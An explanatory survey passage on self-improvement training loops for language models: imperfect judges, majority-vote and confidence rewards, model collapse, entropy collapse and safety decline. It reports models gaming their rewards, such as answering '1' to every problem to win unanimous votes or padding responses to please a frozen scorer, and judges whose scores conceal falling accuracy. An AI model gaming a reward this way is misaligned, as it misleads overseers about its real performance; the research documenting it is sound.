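A judge can have a positive gap at the start and still ruin the model after several rounds. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct, 70% contain ordinary errors and 10% contain persuasive errors. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 30% of those with ordinary errors and all of those with persuasive errors. After each round, the model trains on the answers the judge accepted.

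In the first round, the judge accepts 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.47 of the answers, and 0.16/0.47 = 34.0% of those are correct. The table assumes that training copies the filtered distribution exactly and that the judge's three acceptance rates never change.

| Rounds completed | Correct | Ordinary errors | Persuasive errors | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 47.0% |
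| 1 | 34.0% | 44.7% | 21.3% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 21.6% | 34.4% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 46.3% | 8.5% | 45.2% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 43.7% | 3.0% | 53.3% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 39.2% | 1.0% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

Accuracy more than doubles in three rounds and then falls, while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. Each round multiplies the share of correct answers by 80% divided by the judge's overall acceptance rate, so accuracy rises while the judge accepts less than 80% of all answers and falls once it accepts more. The early gains come from removing ordinary errors. Once those are mostly gone, most of the remaining answers are either correct or persuasive errors, and the judge accepts the persuasive errors more often.

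In the long run, the kind of answer that the judge accepts most often makes up nearly all of the output, however rare it was at the start. If the judge accepted 70% of persuasive errors instead of all of them, accuracy would approach 100%. If it accepted exactly 80% of them, correct answers would always outnumber persuasive errors two to one, and accuracy would level off at 66.7%.

Real training does not copy a distribution exactly. Practice on correct solutions may also remove some errors that the judge accepts, and the judge may change too if it is the same model. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often a judge accepts wrong answers. The judge, gpt-4o-mini, accepted 12% of the wrong GSM8K answers from a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter version. If training has the same effect as size,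 the judge would accept a larger share of the model's wrong answers as the model improved.

The same paper also reports a training loop in which a larger model replaced the answers that the judge rejected, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the replacements. In every round, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong by the judge's estimate, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This shows that a judge's own scores can badly miss a decline. It does not confirm the mechanism in the table, because this was a single training run and its main problem was that the replacements damaged the small model.

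In a simulation where training did work, Rajput and colleagues gave the judge a blind spot, a region of problems where it approved every answer. The error rate after judging levelled off at 25% when the model trained only on corrected answers, and at 30% when it also trained on its own accepted answers. With a perfect judge, the error rate reached zero. Using four judges with independent blind spots, any of which could reject an answer, lowered the 25% rate to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth lowered it only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checked answers were to problems where the judge was already reliable.

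False approval can also stop a model from correcting itself during a single task. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that answered questions about medical images and then reviewed their answers for up to five turns. An ordinary self-check gave false approval in 87.7% of attempts that began with a wrong answer, and an improved check reduced this to 42.7%.

### Predicting where the loop will stop

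Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, use the difference between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to judge answers to predict the whole course of a loop. They measure both abilities by uncertainty, so lower values are better. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of the answers the model gives directly. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same quantity for answers the model selects from several attempts. To select an answer, the model discards the attempts it scores low and takes the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per token.

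Their equations make the gap G = U_s - U_v the driving force of improvement:

dU_s/dt = -αE

dU_v/dt = -βE

E ≈ cG - b

Here t is training time, E is the strength of the drive to improve, and c and b are constants that relate it to the gap. The constants α and β determine how fast the solver and the verifier improve. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = -(α - β)(cG - b)

If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially toward b/c, where the drive is zero and improvement stops. The solver's final uncertainty is

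U_s(∞) = U_s(0) - [α/(α - β)] × [G(0) - b/c]

For example, suppose b is 0, the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier starts at 0.7. If the verifier never improves, β is 0 and the solver stops at 0.7. If the verifier improves a third as fast as the solver, the factor α/(α - β) is 1.5, so the solver improves by 0.45 and the two meet at 0.55. This is the same sum as Yudkowsky's g/(1 - k), with the initial gap as g and β/α as k. Each improvement in the solver brings a smaller one in the verifier, which lets the solver improve further.

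The equations predict a limit because they assume that the solver improves faster than the verifier (α is larger than β). If the two improved at the same rate, the gap between them would never close and the equations would give no limit. The experiments can test the shape of the curve. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds, though they would fit many processes that level off about as well. The model's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. Sun and colleagues call their equations phenomenological, meaning that they fit the observed behaviour but aren't derived from how neural networks learn.

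Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability. The selected answers have lower uncertainty partly because the selection rule favours answers with low uncertainty. A model that grew more confident in its persuasive errors would also seem to improve by this measure.

The equations suggest that selected answers from a better source should raise the limit by about the same amount whether the loop receives them early or late. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, final accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and the timing made little difference. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 was only slightly better than the self-trained models, accuracy did not clearly improve.

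### Training the judge

In these equations, a model can improve further if it gets better at judging answers as it gets better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether learning to solve problems also improves judging. They trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and measured how accurately each could judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy barely changed in the smallest model (45.6% to 46.0%), fell in the middle one (59.8% to 55.2%) and rose in the largest (64.5% to 68.8%).

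Training the same models only to judge their own solutions raised the three figures to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%. It also made them about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them. In each case, the two models' average accuracy over six benchmarks was within 1.5 points. But the correct verdicts came from the answer key, so this was not a closed loop.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found that when a model repeatedly judged and rewrote its own answers, its scores for them rose while their accuracy stayed flat. But the same model could often find the specific error in an answer if it had a correct solution for comparison, so they trained the judge to give the same feedback without that solution. On problems that an eight-billion-parameter model had solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, accuracy after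 20 rounds of feedback was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one.

They then used the trained judge's feedback to train a solver on problems where further RLVR brought no gain. Its first-attempt accuracy on those problems, without feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Much of this improvement may come from practice in using feedback, whatever its source. In a comparison that included even harder problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained judge and to 29.8% when the solver criticised its own answers. In both cases, an answer key still determined the reward.

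## Training with no outside source of correct answers

Without correct answers to check against, a training loop has to reward something else. Researchers have tried rewarding responses that the model itself grades highly, answers that match the most common one among its samples, and the model's confidence as it generates text. A program can compute all three from the model's output alone. Each has produced gains early in training, but the gains are hard to sustain.

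### The model's own grades

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each request.
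3. The same model grades each response out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the loop takes the average.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, and the model trains to prefer the first to the second.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ to the same request x, DPO minimises

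-log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] - β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π₀ is a fixed copy of the model from before the round, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), and β controls how far the model may move from π₀. Both ratios start at 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends only on the order of the grades, not on how high they are.

When GPT-4 compared the model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, the model won 9.94% of comparisons before the first round of self-grading, 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. The model also became better at ranking responses, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applied the method to the smaller Llama-3-8B, whose win rate rose from 26.93% after the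 first iteration to 30.38% after the second and 34.87% after the third, but only to 35.49% after the fourth.

This was not a closed loop, since people wrote the first examples and another model wrote the requests.

### The most common answer as the label

When a problem has a short final answer, a program can count how many samples agree on it. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) fine-tuned a model on the reasoning that led to its most common answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same vote as a reward in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), which trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, which is treated as correct without any check. A solution scores 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model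 on 32 of the solutions.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 and the model makes ten attempts:

| Votes | Pseudo-label | Attempts that get the reward they deserve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for 12; 7 different wrong answers with 1 each | 12 (right) | 10 of 10 |
| 2 for 9; 1 for 12; 7 other wrong answers with 1 each | 9 (wrong) | 7 of 10 |
| 6 for 9; 4 for 12 | 9 (wrong) | 0 of 10 |

In the first row, the model is wrong 70% of the time, but its wrong answers are spread out, so the right answer still wins the vote. It needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, not a majority. In the last row, the model is right more often, but most of its wrong answers are 9, so 9 wins the vote. Training then makes 9 more probable and the correct answer, 12, less probable, and the next vote is likely to be more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability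 of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy would rise from 30% to 100% on the first problem and fall from 40% to zero on the last.

Zuo and colleagues call the second row of the table a "lucky hit" because the label is wrong, but most of the wrong attempts don't match it and correctly score 0. The only attempts that earn a reward in that row are still wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its votes picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. But scoring every attempt 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, since the model was right on only about 13% of attempts.

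The method still raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another competition, the AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial votes. If each problem were a separate skill, training would only make those votes unanimous, and accuracy could not rise above theirs. Practice on some problems must therefore have corrected the votes on others, which can change because the loop takes a new vote at every step.

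Some of the gain probably came from more responses reaching an answer within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH problems, the smaller model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. On the hardest ones, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

Several later methods try to catch majority votes for wrong answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when the samples agree strongly, and also marks some answers as wrong. This helps with weak votes, but not with an error that nearly all the samples share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the answers, which can overturn an error most samples share but also brings in outside evidence. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that the field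 still had no formal account of when such labels are reliable, and proposed one.

### When agreement replaces correctness

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long voting keeps working. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 harder ones from the DAPO project. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 attempts at each. For comparison, they trained the model on the true answers, and tested every version on competition problems outside the training sets.

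On MATH and AIME, training with voting worked about as well as training with the true answers. At its peak, voting roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy on all three sets. On the DAPO problems, the two methods improved at the same rate at first. Accuracy with voting then peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score reached with the true answers, and collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by random words. The MATH run also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

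The reward rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed. If a model always answers 1, its votes are unanimous, so it gets a perfect score by the loop's own measure. The model only had to repeat the same answer to earn the reward, whereas in the earlier example of a judge with a blind spot, it had to produce a persuasive error.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test, so checking the model on 1% of the training problems was enough to choose when to stop. This needs true answers for those problems.
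- **Fixing the labels.** They took the votes once, from the starting model, and never updated them. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy. Always answering 1 no longer pays, because it rarely matches the fixed labels.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's votes agreed most. Three passes through these caused no collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training on true answers for the whole set.

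Training on a small test set did not collapse either. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only 30 problems, as in AIME 2024, the model's answers to each problem soon become unanimous and the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers disagree, so training keeps rewarding agreement until the model finds a shortcut that produces it on every problem.

### Confidence as the reward

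Voting needs answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoided this with a method called INTUITOR, which rewards the model for being confident in each token it writes. For a vocabulary of V possible tokens, the confidence at one position is

-(1/V) Σ log(V × p_j), summed over all tokens j,

where p_j is the probability the model gives to token j as the next one. This is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's own. The average over all positions in a response is its self-certainty.

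With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give a score of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The formula does not take into account whether the response is correct.

INTUITOR samples seven responses to a problem, scores each by the model's self-certainty, and uses those scores in GRPO instead of right-or-wrong marks. The scores almost never tie, so even a problem on which every attempt is wrong produces an update, though that update may have little to do with correctness.

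Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems with different rewards:

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Confidence did slightly worse than the other rewards in mathematics, but it was the only one that improved programming. Zhao and colleagues link this to the longer reasoning the model wrote before its code.

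The confidence scores have to come from the current model. When they came from a frozen copy of the starting model, the model in training learned by about step 100 to add an easy, already solved problem to its response, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Fixing the labels had the opposite effect in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, probably because a fixed label rewards only one answer per problem, whereas a frozen scorer rewards any text that is predictable to it.

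*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports shorter-lived gains from confidence rewards, using the same 3B model and similar settings. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. Most of the early gain was in formatting. On 500 MATH problems, the number of right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 in 20 steps, while the number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40, the number in any format had fallen to 261. (The paper prints 235, but its breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.) Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Qwen2.5-Math, which has had extensive mathematical training, was an exception and kept improving.

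He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared voting and confidence rewards. Performance rose and then fell with every method they tested. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy, and less on engineering choices. In their theory, the methods behave alike because they all strengthen the preferences the model already has. They also found that small training sets prevent collapse, as Shafayat and colleagues had suggested.

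### How close a closed loop comes to true labels

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a self-training loop does without correct answers. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models only a list of Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which. For instance, A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights". If B were telling the truth, A would be a knight, but then A's statement would make B a knave. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possibilities, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

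In the basic version, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and then judges each solution 16 times. A solution counts as correct if at least 60% of its verdicts (10 of 16) are "correct", and as incorrect if at least 60% are "incorrect". The loop discards the rest. The model then trains with DPO to prefer the solutions it labelled correct to those it labelled incorrect. Raising the threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Repeated verdicts cancel out random mistakes, but not those the model makes every time.

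Qi and colleagues also tried three extensions:

- **Feedback.** The model criticises a solution and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. When its verdict changes from incorrect to correct, the two versions form a training pair.
- **Repeated rounds.** The updated model labels new solutions to the same puzzles and trains again.
- **Easy-to-hard order.** The model trains on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.

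The other versions trained only on puzzles with two or three people, and the tests had two to eight. These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model:

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round of self-checking | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| One round with feedback | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
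| Three rounds of self-checking | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-checking, easy to hard | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True labels, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True labels, easy to hard | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

The best closed loop reached 44.8%, compared with 53.3% for the same two stages with true labels. The single-round results should instead be compared with 46.6%. By these comparisons, self-checking achieved about 62% of the gain from true labels, both in one round and in two stages.

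The model's own labels were good enough for the first round but not for the second. Self-checking followed by a round with true labels reached 53.3% on the harder puzzles and 53.2% on the original easy ones, about as good as using true labels throughout. When true labels came first, self-checking raised accuracy only from 46.6% to 48.0% at best. The third round of self-checking is also less encouraging than the table suggests, because only one of the four thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried beat the second round's 43.3%, and a true closed loop would have no answer key for identifying that threshold.

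On the hardest puzzles, accuracy doubled from 10.3% to 20.6%, although the model never trained on puzzles of that size. But its pass@32 over all the puzzles barely changed, from 78.0% at the start to 78.8% after three rounds. The loop had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

The results depended heavily on the model. With feedback, the 12-billion-parameter version rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost matching the 53.6% from one round with true labels. Qi and colleagues attribute this to its being better at revising its own work. But the comparison covers only one round, and in the smaller model the gap widened in the second round. The one-billion-parameter version went from 7.8% to 8.4% at the strictest threshold and got worse at the others. Even true labels raised it only to 12.5%, so poor judgement was not its only problem. Qwen2.5-7B, from a different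 family, rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% with true labels.

The four-billion-parameter model may have gained more than the smallest one because it was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In a test with 50 of each, it accepted 26 right and 21 wrong solutions before training, and 31 right and 9 wrong after one round, so learning to solve the puzzles had also made it a better judge. The smallest model started at 16 and 15, hardly better than guessing, and reached only 18 and 11.

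The gains were smaller outside these puzzles. After training on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a broad set of reasoning problems, the four-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and did not improve on GSM8K. Doubling the number of examples added little, and accuracy fell on two of the tests. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably judge open-ended solutions, but they could not confirm this because many of the problems have no answer that a program can check.

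They also limit their conclusion to this minimal closed loop. Their experiments do not establish an upper limit on the gains from methods that add tools, other models, stronger verifiers or interaction with an environment.

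## What repeated rounds do to variety and behaviour

Each round of a self-improvement loop trains the model on a limited sample of its own answers, and anything missing from that sample tends to become rarer in the next model. Over many rounds, a model can lose unusual answers, including correct ones, while its average score rises. It can also lose behaviours that the loop never scores, such as refusing to write malware.

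### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when each model learns from the previous model's output. Early on, the models lose rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is that every sample is finite, so rare cases can drop out by chance.

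A normal distribution (a bell curve) shows how this works. Draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n samples from the new one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too low on average:

expected new variance = (1 - 1/n) × old variance

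With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its starting value. A few runs with high variance pull up this average, so most runs end lower, and the median is about 13%.

Dividing by n - 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant from round to round. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

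Larger samples slow this down. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of rounds before the variance vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n. They also studied a model that only learns how often each word occurs. If a word appears m times in the original data, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least 1 - e^(-m/k). Over ten rounds, that is at least 63% for a word that appears ten times and practically 100% for one that appears a hundred times.

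Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, measuring its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, which were trained only on generated text, did 20 to 28 points worse. The models generated this text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so the method itself removed some unusual text.

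### Replacing data or adding to it

In these examples, each round's data replaces everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new data to the old. For linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly. If c is the error of the first model, which learns from real data, then after k rounds the error is

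- with replacement, c × k
- with accumulation, c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/k²), which never exceeds 1.645c.

After 100 rounds, replacing the old data each time has multiplied the squared error by 100, while adding new data to the old has multiplied it by about 1.63. When data accumulates, the data from round i makes up 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as far as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

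Small language models behaved similarly. The team trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had them write new stories, and trained fresh models on the results. Each generation got worse at predicting the original stories if the new stories replaced the old data, but stayed as good or improved if the data accumulated. When the team enlarged the generated dataset each round but left out the original stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original data matters as well as the amount. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

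*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because it compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, whereas they test whether the error keeps growing. Synthetic data can make a model somewhat worse without making it worse every round. In *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They consider the worst predictions unrealistic because developers don't delete all their earlier data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

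### What a verifier changes

These experiments include no check on the quality of the generated data. A self-improvement loop with a reliable verifier discards wrong answers, so errors don't build up in the same way. But the verifier doesn't preserve variety among the right answers.

Suppose 90% of a model's right answers to a problem use method A and 10% use method B, and the loop keeps ten right answers each round. The chance that none of them uses B is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If training copied the kept answers exactly, B would then be gone for good. Under the same assumption, one method would always take over after enough rounds, and a result from Suresh and colleagues for two-way choices implies that it would be A 90% of the time. Real models learn from many problems at once, which should slow the loss, but the verifier doesn't prevent it because it gives A and B the same score. Losing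 B could matter later if only B works on a harder problem.

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) examines why some experiments report improvement and others report collapse. Those that report improvement usually combine a capable model with carefully designed prompts or filters, and measure performance on tasks. Those that report collapse usually let a small model write freely, and measure how well it predicts its original training text. The study let capable models write freely and used both measures. In each of three rounds, OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote a billion tokens from prompts of at most 64 tokens of real text, then trained on what they had written.

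After three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks had fallen in every setting, from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. The models also got worse at predicting the original training text. Weak models and the choice of measure therefore can't fully explain the collapse seen elsewhere. The training procedure didn't cause the decline either, since the same procedure with real text improved the smaller model.

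Loss of variety didn't explain the decline either, because the variety of the generated text had no consistent relationship with the scores. The text's quality is a more likely cause. GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. Selecting text by how predictable it was to the model brought no gain over the starting model.

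Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful loops probably depend on outside intelligence that people build into them. They did not test this by adding a verifier, but their conclusion is consistent with the experiments in which true answers gave larger or longer-lasting gains than the model's own labels.

Self-training can make a model worse at problems it could already solve, even when an answer key filters its output. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three rounds of self-training, with either an answer key or a majority vote as the filter. They tested it on 1,163 mathematics problems, many of which it originally solved about half the time. Between 88 and 106 problems went from solved (a success rate of at least 50%) to unsolved (below about 41%). Retesting an untrained copy produced only 8 such changes. The rate of these losses would be lower on an ordinary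 set of problems, which has fewer borderline cases.

### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety faster than random loss would. The usual measure is the entropy of the model's choice of next token:

H = -Σ p_j log p_j, summed over all tokens j

Here p_j is the probability of token j. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give an entropy of 1.39. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Researchers average the entropy over the tokens the model writes during training, and they call it entropy collapse when the average falls very low. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

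A simplified model with one adjustable score per answer shows why this happens. Suppose only answers A and B are right, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The success rate is 0.4, so each right attempt has a weight of 1 - 0.4 = 0.6. A turns up three times as often as B, so its score rises by an average of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 per unit of step size, while B's rises by 0.06. The ratio of A's probability to B's starts at three to one and keeps growing. Filtering and fine-tuning would keep it at three to one on average, apart from the random losses described above.

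Low entropy leaves later rounds with less to learn from. For example, two models could both average 50% on a set of problems, where the first solves every problem half the time and the second solves half the problems 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, GRPO gets no signal from about 92% of the second model's problems, compared with under 1% of the first's. The first model's pass@8 is over 99%, while the second's is about 54%. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes theoretical work that also concludes that less varied output restricts the gradients available for further training and so lowers final performance.

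*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three things that affect how entropy changes: the limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, the number of updates made before the model samples new answers, and the variety of the training problems. It also found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely tended to have confidence that matched their accuracy less well. This is a particular problem for loops that use confidence or agreement as the reward. These loops also directly reward less varied answers, as with the model that learned to answer 1 to everything. When a model sets its own problems, those can lose variety too.

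### Ways to preserve variety

**Keeping old data** has the clearest measured benefit. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly, instead of by 20 to 28 points. Those runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison is not exact. The experiments with accumulated stories also suggest that keeping old data helps. Both cases concern text prediction, however, and old data may do less to preserve rare ways of solving a problem if it contains few examples of them.

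**Penalising distance from the starting model** changes the training objective to the average reward minus β × KL(π‖π₀), where π is the current model, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the π that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) and keeps the proportions among right answers the same. In the example above, A would stay three times as likely as B.

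The penalty also limits how much the model can improve. With β = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer can rise by a factor of at most about 22,000. This hardly matters for a problem the model already solves 20% of the time, but a problem it solves once in a million attempts can reach only about 2%. With β = 0.01, the limit practically disappears, but the penalty may do little to preserve variety over the length of a real training run. Researchers disagree about the penalty's value in practice. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that it preserves entropy, but omits the penalty from its experiments because other teams had found that it often made no difference or did harm on reasoning tasks.

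**Giving rare answers more weight.** In the example, giving each B attempt three times the weight of an A attempt would remove A's advantage. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that methods that promote rare or varied answers have reduced entropy collapse and improved accuracy. Promoting answers just for being rare would also reward unusual mistakes, so the method still needs a good verifier.

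Higher entropy is not always better. *What Broke & Why* also describes the opposite failure, in which entropy rises until the output is incoherent.

### Safety behaviour while scores rise

A loop that rewards only right answers does not directly reward a model for keeping anything else it has learned. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the effect on safety. They tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after Absolute Zero, a loop in which a model sets itself coding tasks and a program checks its solutions. The figures for HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, which contain many kinds of harmful requests, are the share of safe responses. The figures for RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious code, are the share of refusals.

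| Starting model | MATH500 accuracy | HarmBench, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.8% → 74.4% | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| 14B base | 66.2% → 76.2% | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| 7B coder | 54.0% → 72.6% | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 54.8% → 78.6% | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

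Some of these changes are small. The first HarmBench drop is 18 of 400 requests, which could be due to chance. But every model scored lower on every safety test it took, including SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two smaller models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

Part of the decline may come from greater ability. On another test, HEx-PHI, a response counts as safe unless it fully carries out the harmful request, so a model can lose points by becoming more competent. Greater ability can't explain the RedCode-Gen results, because bad code doesn't count as a refusal there.

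Shao and colleagues found only ordinary coding tasks in the training data, with no explicitly harmful content, so the data was not an obvious cause. When they fine-tuned the original 7B coder model on the correct solutions the loop had produced, its HarmBench score fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suspect the pressure to improve at the task overwrites shallow safety training. The experiment doesn't establish this, because both methods apply such pressure, but it shows that keeping only correct, harmless examples is not enough to preserve safety.

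After the loop, the team reversed some of the decline in safety by training the 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety. This raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the original 64.0%.

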